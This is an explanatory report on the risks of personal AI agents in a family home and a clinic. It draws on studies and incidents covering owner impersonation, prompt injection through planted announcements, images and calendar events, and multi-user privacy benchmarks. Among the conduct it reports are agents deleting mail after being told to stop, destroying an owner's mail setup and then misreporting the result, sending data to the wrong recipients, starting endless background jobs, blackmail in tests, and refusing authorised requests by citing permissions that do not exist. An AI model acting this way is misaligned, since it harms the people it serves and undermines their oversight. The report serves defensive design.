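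Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, along with the display name. The agent could then compare a sender's ID with the owner's in every channel, including a new one. This would have exposed both impostors if the agent had made the comparison.

The agent also has to receive the ID. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related frameworks in *SudoBench* and found that none of them passes a stable user ID to the model. One passes the sender's first name, which is neither verified nor unique. Ash clearly had access to Discord IDs, so whether the model receives an ID may depend on the version or the chat service. An owner who relies on this check should test it from a second account with a copied name.

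Even a reliable ID works only on the service that issued it. Knowing Chris's Discord ID does not help the agent judge an email signed "Chris". An ID also identifies an account, not the person using it, so a child who picks up a parent's unlocked phone can send messages under the parent's ID.

Another case shows how hard it is to deal with a stolen account. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's mail and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it. However, they checked by sending a question to Andy's Discord account and took the reply as proof, although a thief in control of the account would have given the same reply. The two agents then reassured each other, even though both were relying on that one account. The researcher also offered evidence such as a photograph, which Doug rejected because the person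 making the claim had chosen it. That is sensible, but a real owner who had lost an account would have no way to regain control through the agent. The family's parents would need to agree in advance on another way to regain control, for example through the machine the agent runs on.

### What the agents refused

The agents often resisted more technical attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to spread a fake system announcement containing encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the text, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused instructions placed in an image, and invented configuration commands and tags claiming administrator rights, in more than 14 variations.

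Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already given away the bank account number, refused to change that number in the stored mail. The researcher argued that Jarvis must be meant to edit the files because it had access to them, but Jarvis would only use the mail program's normal functions.

Shapira and colleagues think the agent that faced the fake announcement and the tags was responding to the content of the requests rather than to their format or claimed authority. This also fits the failures, since forging an email sounds wrong whoever asks for it, while sharing a table of recent emails sounds harmless and is a breach only because of who receives it. It also fits Ash's later obedience to some harmful rules that were presented as "holidays" in a document a non-owner could edit. This reading is plausible,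 but it rests on few cases.

Doug and Mira, two agents with the same owner, Andy, ran on the same underlying model, yet when a researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira in a shared channel that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira agreed to be stricter and asked Andy how careful they should be. Neither agent knew what Andy wanted. Shapira and colleagues describe the general problem as the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent account of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes to each. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful.

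### Why one list of trusted people is not enough

If the only safeguard is a single list of people whom the agent may obey, each person gets either everything the agent can do or nothing. The table shows how badly that fits five people who might contact the agents in the two invented examples.

| Person | May ask for | May learn | Should not get just by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the family | A lift, a reminder, a change to their own activities | Their own plans, when a parent will be home | A door code for a friend, a parent's messages |
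| Babysitter | A change of hours, more heating during the visit | When the parents will return, allergies, that evening's door code | Holiday dates, a code that works next week |
| Estranged partner | A swap of days with the children | The children's school events and medical appointments | The other parent's whereabouts or visitors, the lock |
| Contractor repairing the clinic's computers | A time to visit | Opening hours, who will let them in | The patient calendar, staff mail |
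| Patient | To book, move or cancel their own appointment | Their own appointment times | Anything about another patient, including whether that person is one |

A single list of people the agent listens to is too coarse for someone like a babysitter. It either lets her ask for a front door code while the family is on holiday or stops her from telling the agent that her bus is late. Her permissions should also expire, so that the code she needs on Saturday evening does not work on Sunday. Permission to read something should be separate from permission to change it, because she needs to know about a nut allergy but should not be able to delete the note about it.

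The estranged partner is harder to handle than a stranger. They know the family's habits, can imitate the other parent's tone, and may still have access to old devices and calendars. They may also have a right to know about the children. Even when an identity check confirms who is asking, the agent still has to decide which requests to grant.

The estranged partner may be the owner. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of how domestic workers in the UK see smart home devices, one participant's father had bought the family's cameras and held the only administrator account. If the person with that account moves out, the system still treats them as the owner. In the invented family both parents own the agent, so after a separation each could still read the other's plans until one of them lost access.

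Owners aren't automatically entitled to everything the agent knows. A fifteen-year-old might ask the family's agent to book a doctor's appointment and keep it private. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) describes a design in which the agents that act as therapist, household manager and tutor have separate memories and ask family members, especially teenagers, before passing on safety-related information. A family would still have to decide what happens when the teenager says no.

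Private information can also reach the wrong person when everybody behaves well. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out that OpenClaw's direct messages may share one session unless the owner sets up stronger separation. In its example, a student tells a laboratory's agent about a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. Another student later asks who is free on Friday, and the agent may use this information in its answer. In the clinic, the agent could reveal a nurse's private information in the same way when a colleague asks who can cover a shift.

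### Can models keep several people's rights apart?

An owner could give the agent a written list of each person's rights, but the model would still have to apply it. Most models learn from conversations with one user at a time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this leaves them with no reliable way to track which information belongs to whom. When several people share an agent, the software typically labels each message with its sender's name and puts all the messages into the part of the context meant for a single user.

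*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how 26 models handle such requests. In one task, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. The list doesn't follow rank, so a senior manager may have no access. Simulated users question the model for up to ten rounds, and in some versions those without access falsely claim to have permission, apply pressure or role-play. The privacy score measures how well the model keeps the information from people without access, and the utility score measures how well it serves those who have it. The table shows five of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100.

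| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |

GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but it often failed to give answers to people who were entitled to them. A clinic using such an agent would keep its records private, but its doctors would get frustrated and might look for a less careful tool. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with open weights, did well on both measures, so protecting information doesn't have to conflict with answering the people entitled to it.

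Privacy scores often fell as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. A short trial before the agent goes into use could therefore overstate how well it will protect private information over a week of real questions.

One precaution is to give each person a separate conversation with the agent. Yang and colleagues tested this by repeating the task with four models, with only one person talking to the model at a time. All four served authorised people better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept secrets better, but the other three leaked more when they were alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaks in 32% of conversations. In both versions the model had the confidential information in its context. So giving the plumber a private chat with the family's agent does little to protect the holiday dates if they are in that chat's context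 too.

Job titles can also mislead a model. In another task, Yang and colleagues gave the most junior person the highest authority and told the model to go by responsibility for the task, not by title. Three of the four models handled this well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 became 6.7 percentage points less accurate. The clinic could easily have a receptionist in charge of the rota and a doctor who wants to change it.

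Even without secrets or attackers, agents have difficulty serving several people. The best model arranged a valid meeting in 80.1% of cases. Yang and colleagues retested four models with the same calendars and constraints but with one organiser answering for everybody, and the models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. The success rates depended on which model played the users, so they are better for comparing conditions than for predicting how often a real agent will book correctly.

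Siu and colleagues tested whether a model acts differently when only a person's authority changes. They wrote 135 pairs of scenarios set in an invented consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse in the other. In some pairs, the difference is the permissions of the user making the request. In others, the request comes from a document, and the difference is the document's author or the permissions that apply to it. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

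Without information about authority, a model cannot distinguish between the two requests in a pair. The ten models Siu and colleagues tested passed 5.8% of pairs, through random variation, and carried out both requests in 55%. When the models were given the author of each text and the session's permissions, they passed 49%. The improvement came almost entirely from refusing more unauthorised requests, 86% compared with 40% before. The models carried out only about 63% of authorised requests, hardly more than before.

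Of 500 sampled authorised requests that the models failed to carry out, they refused 22% on the grounds that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning who was asking. In another 12%, the model claimed that the user lacked a permission, though the software had returned no such message. Siu and colleagues also built a smaller set of 45 pairs about an invented hospital. On pairs that differed in the user's own permissions, the model passed 39% when it could see those permissions.

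These tests are somewhat harsh, because the agent had at most five turns and some failures came from running out of them. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that telling the agent who may do what is worthwhile but not enough.

Software outside the model can block every request that breaks the rules. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) report in *Harness-MU* that one such system preserved privacy against all the access-control attacks in Yang and colleagues' test. But such software can't fix needless refusals. Siu and colleagues calculated that perfect blocking would raise their pass rate only from 49% to 63%, because the software can't carry out an action the model never attempts.

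Rules for one agent are also not enough if it can ask another agent for help. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a test in which an ordinary employee could message a shared agent but not a private one that held a confidential memo about a company takeover. The two agents could message each other, and the employee obtained protected details from the memo through the shared agent, which also saved them in a file in the group's workspace. The same could happen in the clinic if the practice manager had a private assistant that answered whatever the shared agent asked. To prevent this, the assistant would need to check which member of staff the question came from, not just that a trusted agent had passed it on.

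## Actions the agent takes without being asked

An agent can take an out-of-channel action even when no outsider has asked for anything, as the clinic's agent did when it sent a patient list to a staffing agency. Several real cases became public in 2026. Their causes differed, so a safeguard that would have prevented one often would not have prevented another.

### An instruction that dropped out

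Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was running the OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini at home. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot of the conversation, which shows the agent running a command to discard all mail from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent continued, and she ran to the Mac mini to kill the processes.

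Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the framework replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter version as it approaches that limit. By her account, her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shorter version kept the task of clearing out the inbox but left out the rule about waiting. Her explanation fits the fact that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, where the conversation would have stayed short.

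According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw partly guards against such losses by prompting the agent to save important information to memory before compaction, but the model has to choose what is important. Yue gave her rule in the chat. If she had put it in the agent's standing instructions, which are in the context on every turn, it would probably have survived compaction, although the model could still have broken it. If the agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it, losing the rule would have done no harm.

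The lost rule doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, since those messages were new. An owner needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model reading a message and obeying it.

### Too many messages, the wrong channel and an unapproved email

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw in late January 2026 to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. It sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife, and others to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd blamed the software, which he called half-baked and haphazardly put together.

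A faulty connection can cause a flood like this without the model making 500 separate bad decisions. If the connection feeds the agent's own messages back to it as new ones, each reply triggers another. It is unknown whether that happened to Boyd. Whatever the cause, an hourly message limit enforced by the messaging software would have kept the damage small. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the agent from messaging random contacts.

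An agent can disclose private information with a single message. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, used Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI company, to run several personal agents, including a "CFO" that wrote a monthly report on his bank accounts. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, says that Mac gave the CFO agent read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it instead posted the report to a channel called "Exec-team" in Slack, the chat service his company's staff used.

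The message went out under Mac's name, so his colleagues had no sign that an agent had written it. It gave his personal bank balance, savings and largest expenses, though his head of product assumed he had meant to post the company's balance. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, adds that the message described in detail a home gym he was building in a barn. When Mac complained, the bot apologised and said it would delete the post if it was still up.

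Mac had asked for the report, but the agent sent it to the wrong place. The similar names explain part of the mistake, but the agent also had to have access to the company's Slack, which a personal finance agent didn't need. Mac had connected Slack to one of his other agents, and all of them shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) similarly traces the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. The agent's read-only access to the bank prevented it from moving money but didn't limit where it could send what it had read. Afterwards Mac disconnected everything, including his calendars.

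If the parents' chat is called "Home" and the neighbours' group is called "Home Street", an agent that finds chats by name might send the family's holiday dates to the neighbours. It would be safer for the parents to set the destination in the software using the chat's permanent ID.

In August, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote that Instinct, an invite-only personal assistant she was testing, had emailed someone in her name "without checking with me first". She called the message innocuous but then cut off Instinct's access to her mail. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero," she wrote, as quoted in The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026). Her account doesn't establish whether Instinct lacked an approval step for this kind of email or had one that failed. The company later told the *Wall Street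 Journal* that it was taking testers' concerns seriously.

Stanton's reaction was reasonable even though the email did no damage. She had learned that the assistant could send mail without her approval, and the next email might do harm. A harmless unapproved action lets an owner discover a missing control before its absence leads to damage.

### Drastic remedies and shortcuts

In the two-week laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash wiped its own mail setup to protect a secret. A researcher who was not its owner had emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep this to itself. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, and she rejected the weaker solutions it offered.

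As the researcher kept pressing, Ash looked for other tools and found that it could reset the whole mail account on its machine. She told it to go ahead. It kept looking for alternatives, then proposed the reset again as a "nuclear" option. She approved, it asked her to confirm, and she approved again. Ash then reset the account and lost its access to mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner, Chris, found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset had affected only the local setup, which Chris had to reinstall by hand.

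Ash could have suggested that the researcher change the password, which would have made the email worthless. Instead it destroyed something that belonged to Chris, and this didn't solve the researcher's problem. Ash asked for confirmation twice before acting, but both times it asked the person who was pressing for the deletion. It never asked Chris, whose mail was at stake. So a rule that an agent must confirm drastic actions is incomplete unless it specifies who can confirm them.

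The next day, Chris asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which drew further attention to the secret. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

An agent can also complete the right task by a method the user would have ruled out. *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, 2026) describes a man named Andrew who asked his assistant to book a gym class. The assistant found a shortcut he had never approved, and lawyers in several countries were soon arguing over who, if anyone, had committed a crime. Asking Andrew to confirm the booking might not have helped, because he wanted the booking. The request would have had to show him how the agent planned to get it.

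### Acting on moral grounds

In all these cases the agent misjudged what its owner wanted or whose wishes counted. An agent might also act regardless of what its owner wants, because something in its context looks like wrongdoing. Asking the owner first is a less obvious remedy here, since the owner may be the one it suspects.

Anthropic documented unrequested actions by Claude Opus 4 in the model's May 2025 system card, the safety report published with it. When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools and an instruction to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the press and the authorities. In one test, it wrote to regulators after finding signs that a fictional drug company had falsified trial results. Because the testers told the model to act boldly, the results don't show what it would do with an ordinary family's mail.

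A similar story about ChatGPT spread in September 2026. On the 20th, the X user Katie Miller shared screenshots from Reddit in which ChatGPT appeared to say that it had searched a user's connected Gmail account and emailed the FBI. Miller wrote that nobody had prompted it to do so. Her post had more than 8.2 million views when IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) appeared, but the article found no independent evidence that the email had been sent, so this remains an allegation. Even genuine screenshots would prove only that ChatGPT described sending an email, and Ash's false report about the secret shows how unreliable such descriptions can be. A copy in the sent folder or the mail provider's log would be much better evidence. It is also unclear why ChatGPT would have sent the email, since misreading a request could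 have led to the same result.

The main argument against letting agents act as informants is that they can be mistaken or deceived. Ash warned all its contacts because of an emergency that an impostor had invented. Suppose the clinic's agent finds emails suggesting that a doctor bills for visits that never took place. The emails might be real, they might be one side of a correction the accountant has already made, or a resentful former employee might have forged them. The agent can't phone the accountant or look at the appointment book on the desk.

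Shapira and colleagues cite research on human misconduct finding that people do harm more easily when they have a moral justification for it. They see a resemblance in Ash, which wrote a post about the mail reset praising its own ability to refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". The comparison is only suggestive, because they make no claims about what goes on inside the agent.

An employee who found proof of a serious crime might have a duty to report it, and an agent that handles the same files may be the only one to notice. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because the model's judgement isn't good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.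 OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, told models in its 2025 revisions not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. Under both policies, an agent can still raise its concern with the user or refuse to help.

### Laboratory tests of unrequested actions

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known early experiments on agents with access to company mail. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and control of email at fictional companies. The models then received information that they would be replaced, or that the company's goals no longer matched theirs. Many responded by blackmailing an executive or leaking documents. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement or achieve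 their goals, and knew of no such case in real use. The experiments show that models of that generation could take extreme actions nobody had requested, but they are a poor guide to everyday mistakes such as Mac's.

Tests in 2026 have come closer to ordinary office work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported on an evaluation that counted unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. Astra produced 89% fewer of them than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 had a little under half as many as Sol. These percentages don't show how often any of the models failed. If Sol had caused an unintended outcome in 20% of tasks, Astra would have done so in about 2%, or about one a day at a clinic that gives its agent fifty tasks a day. Extra confirmation steps and automated review of the agent's actions further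 improved the results of OpenAI's evaluation.

In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it needed. Another test was based on an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. It measured whether a model overstepped its limits when given a very hard or impossible task. According to OpenAI, Sol overstepped them in 48% of cases and Astra in none, without the safeguards used in the released product.

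A score of zero depends heavily on the test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than Sol in simulated hacking exercises with some safeguards off. Sample size also matters, because a model with no failures in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

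Progress between models has also been uneven. Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model acted without users' permission and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Its successor came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

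For an owner, an agent's failure to report a problem can be as bad as an improper action. If the family's agent can't connect to the lock and doesn't say so, the babysitter is left outside with a code that doesn't work. If an agent takes fewer unrequested actions but reports its work less reliably, the unrequested actions it still takes are also harder to find.

### How often it happens

In public cases, agents in real use have deleted mail, flooded contacts with messages and posted to the wrong channel. These cases don't establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble.

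These cases are also far from a random sample. Yue's story spread partly because her job is to keep AI systems under control, and Mac's because the details were embarrassing. Less amusing failures get less attention, and owners may never learn of others. Mac found out because a colleague messaged him, and he might not have known for months if the agent had sent the report to a stranger.

Incident databases collect such stories but can't correct their flaws. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry on Yue's inbox, rests on a single news report and says the agent "attempted" to delete her emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a machine-written summary of the same event, says it deleted hundreds. The OECD's database classifies the Instinct case as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had been confirmed. The entry's title, *Instinct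 AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, refers to emails, although Stanton described only one. Incident counts from these databases would therefore reflect press coverage and classification rules as much as agent behaviour.

Companies with access to logs can do better, but their searches are incomplete too. In September OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done on the internet during training and testing. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce separately found that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce also found other rogue activity, some of which it couldn't clearly attribute to OpenAI. Some banks have seen agents in customers' accounts try to do things that appeared independent of the customer's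 instructions, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). But a bank can't read what the customer told the agent.

There is also evidence that agents show too little initiative. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents heartbeats and scheduled jobs, which would have let them make a plan and carry it out unprompted, but the agents rarely did. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owner had told them to act autonomously, as Ash's owner had. Scheduled tasks often failed to run at first, which may explain some of the passivity, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after an upgrade on 10 February fixed part of the problem.

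That finding concerns two models in early versions of OpenClaw, and a product can be built to act unprompted even if its model would not do so by itself. In November the security company NewCore published a five-day study of two Grok Bots on its employees' accounts, which Heaton summarises. The bots made 31 requests to read calendars, mail and other services while nobody was talking to them, sometimes with the employee's laptop shut. One employee had declined the bot's offer of a morning check-in four times. None of the requests appeared in the bots' chat history, and they reached no data only because NewCore held each one for approval and none was approved. NewCore sells this kind of control, so it has an interest in the result. But xAI, which makes the bots, confirmed that background check-ins are a built-in feature, and has since added a setting that lets administrators turn them off.

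The two findings are compatible because the laboratory's agents rarely started anything on their own, while Grok Bot's makers had built it to do so. Most of the damage in the public cases came from agents already working on a request from their owner. Yue had asked for suggestions, Mac for a report and Andrew for a gym class. An owner who switches off every timer would still have to worry about how the agent carries out ordinary requests.

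### How much initiative an agent should have

Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, argues that agents need permission rules before they act. Such rules could require approval for nearly everything or for almost nothing. If the family's agent asks before adding each football match to the calendar, it saves the parents little or no work, and they may start approving requests without reading them. If it never asks, it will sooner or later send something they would have stopped.

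*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Shapira and colleagues cite, provides a way to think about the trade-off. It is a simple mathematical model of a machine that is unsure what its owner wants and can act, do nothing or let the owner decide. Let U be the value of an action to the owner, which is negative if the owner wouldn't want it. Acting without asking is worth E[U], the average over everything U might be, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the agent asks, the owner will allow the action only when U is positive, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the better of the other two. Adding a cost c for interrupting the owner, which the original model leaves out, means the agent should ask when

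E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) > c.

Suppose an agent estimates a 95% chance that a parent wants a match on the calendar, and that adding it saves two minutes if the parent wants it and wastes five minutes if not. Adding it without asking saves an average of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 5 = 1.65 minutes. Asking first saves an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 minutes, minus the time the parent takes to answer. The agent should therefore ask only if the parent can answer in under 15 seconds.

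Now suppose the clinic's agent is 95% sure that the practice manager would want the patient list sent to the staffing agency. Sending it saves ten minutes if the agent is right, but a mistake causes a privacy breach that takes 10,000 minutes to deal with. On average, sending the list without asking loses about 490 minutes, while asking first saves 9.5 minutes, less the time it takes to answer. The agent is equally confident in both cases, but it should ask in the second because a mistake would be much worse.

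The weakness of this approach is that the agent has to supply the probabilities. An agent that assigns no probability to having the wrong channel will calculate that asking is worth nothing, and nothing in Mac's account suggests that his agent was uncertain. Shapira and colleagues think their agents had a related limitation. They rate the agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. Agents at that level can carry out well-defined tasks, but an agent must reach level 3 to also recognise when a task is beyond it and hand it back to a person.

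The dispute is therefore largely about whether an agent is unsure in the cases where it should ask. If it is, it can decide for itself when to ask, and the owner gets few interruptions. Otherwise, the owner needs fixed rules that apply however confident the agent is, such as requiring approval for any message to a new recipient. Fixed rules will sometimes stop a harmless email, but they would have stopped Mac's report if his own chat had been the only approved destination. The evidence favours fixed rules for consequential actions, at least for now. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they may well be confident when they make the remaining ones, and so not ask first.

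Developers try to combine the two in their published rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude acknowledges that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task. It suggests that Claude ask a person and keep working in the meantime, or make choices that are easy to reverse. It also asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user and to limit side effects. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards for scope, authorisation and openness about its actions, according to Cross.

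These documents describe how a model should behave, but a product that uses the model may follow a different policy. OpenAI offers confirmation policies in ChatGPT Work and Codex that can require approval before consequential actions, so what the agent may do unasked depends partly on how the organisation sets them. Grok Bot's background check-ins are on unless an administrator turns them off. Before the clinic connects an agent to its mail, the practice manager would need to find out which actions the product holds for approval by default, and test whether it holds an email to a new address.

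## Timers, scheduled jobs and memory

When an agent asks before sending an email, the person who approves it usually sees the result within minutes. An agent that works from timers, stored jobs and its own notes may act days after anyone last spoke to it, when the original request is no longer in its context. This makes it harder to tell whether anyone asked for the action, and lets an outsider plant a request today that takes effect next week.

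### OpenClaw's heartbeat

In the version OpenClaw documented in July 2026, a timer in the software around the model went off every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The software then sent the model a standard prompt where a user's message would normally go. The prompt contained instructions to read a checklist file, follow it strictly, and not revive tasks from earlier chats. The model could call tools as in any other run. If nothing needed attention, it replied with a fixed code word, and the software discarded the reply.

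The checklist could hold general reminders, such as looking for anything urgent in the inbox, and tasks with their own intervals. One sample task checked every two hours for upcoming meetings that needed preparation or follow-up. The checklist was an ordinary file that the agent could edit on request. In the two-week laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, a non-owner got the agent Ash to edit its checklist, though only to add a timestamp. If the new line had been an instruction, a working heartbeat would have sent it to the model 48 times a day.

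Some defaults could surprise an owner. The software skipped the heartbeat if the checklist file was empty, but if the file was missing, the heartbeat still ran and the model decided what to do. An owner who deleted the file to stop the heartbeat would therefore have given the agent more freedom. By default, the heartbeat sent no messages to outside chat services, although the agent could still use its tools. Even with delivery switched on, the software dropped any reply that began or ended with the code word and had no more than 300 other characters. It could therefore drop a short note saying that the agent had sent the plumber a door code. The note might still be in the full transcript, which few owners read.

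Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a similar timer. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, it too stays quiet when there is nothing to report, but it keeps approval prompts and failures visible. The timer's prompt also includes an instruction to stop when nothing meaningful has changed, so that the agent doesn't invent work.

### Jobs that run at a set time

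OpenClaw used to call its scheduled jobs cron jobs, after cron, a Unix program that runs commands on a schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, the scheduler can either add a job's task to the agent's main conversation at the next heartbeat or start a separate session for it. In Hermes Agent, scheduled jobs start in fresh sessions with no memory of the chat where someone requested them, so Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* tells users to put everything the agent needs into the job's prompt.

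A scheduled job can omit part of the original request. Suppose a parent writes on Monday, "Let the plumber in on Thursday at ten, but only if one of us is home." The agent stores a job to create a door code for the plumber on Thursday at ten. On Thursday, a new session runs the job and creates the code. The parent's condition was in Monday's chat, which isn't loaded into the new session. Summer Yue's agent seems to have lost her instruction to wait in a similar way, when the software shortened a long conversation.

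OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that regular checks, previously run by a separate heartbeat, are now ordinary scheduled jobs, which the project calls automations. Each has its own schedule, prompt, delivery settings and run history, and the owner can list them all, including disabled ones, so they are easier to inspect than one shared checklist. An upgrade tool converts old heartbeats into jobs, which OpenClaw says keep the old ones' authority to use tools. An owner who upgrades should therefore read through the list, because a forgotten check may still be able to send mail.

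When a user keeps asking for the same thing, the agent offers to schedule it. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the agent restates the schedule and task in plain words and creates the job only after the user confirms. It then runs the job once immediately to show the user the result, and removes the job if the test fails. The test is a real run, which works well for a morning news summary, but a job that creates a door code for Saturday's babysitter could create one on Wednesday. The procedure is also only guidance, which the model might not follow, but OpenClaw's tool rules and approval settings apply either way.

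Commercial agents also run on timers, as with Shane Mac's monthly bank report and Grok Bot's background check-ins. Before relying on such a feature, an owner needs to find out where the product lists its stored jobs, whether a run can access the original request, and whether the agent reports what it did while unattended.

### How a calendar entry becomes a scheduled job

A calendar event can act as a scheduled job if an agent checks the calendar regularly. The event has a time and some text, which the agent can treat as an instruction and carry out. If the family's agent looks every two hours for events that need preparation, an event called "Heating to 21 for Grandma" may be enough to make it turn up the heating.

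The parents may want that, but the football club can also put events on the calendar, and so can a stranger if the calendar shows invitations before anyone accepts them. The planted invitation that used Gemini to open a window took effect only after the user said "thanks", whereas an agent on a timer can act without a message from the user. A recurring event works as a recurring job, and its organiser can usually change the text after a parent has accepted it. These events don't appear in the scheduler's list of jobs, so a parent who checks the list will find nothing wrong.

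A timer also gives planted text many chances to work, as repeated emails do. An agent that checks the calendar every two hours would read the same event 84 times in a week. The risk probably grows more slowly than with a series of different emails, because a model that ignores some text once is likely to ignore it again.

A safer design lets the agent use calendar events as information but requires a job in the scheduler for any consequential action. The agent could still mention in its morning summary that the grandmother is coming and ask whether to turn up the heating. The parents would have to approve some things they had already written on the calendar, but they would have a single list of what the agent will do.

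### Background jobs with no end

Shapira and colleagues became interested in endless loops when two of their agents kept replying to each other and the owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The researchers then tried to cause a real loop, using requests from a non-owner on Discord.

The attempts failed at first. When the non-owner asked Ash to check for recently changed files until nothing was changing, it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. The non-owner then asked it to write the time of each check into the heartbeat checklist and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources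 and scripts that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

In another attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to compare notes with an agent called Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code publicly to compare the two. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

Finally, the non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux created a cron job with no end date to check for messages from Ash.

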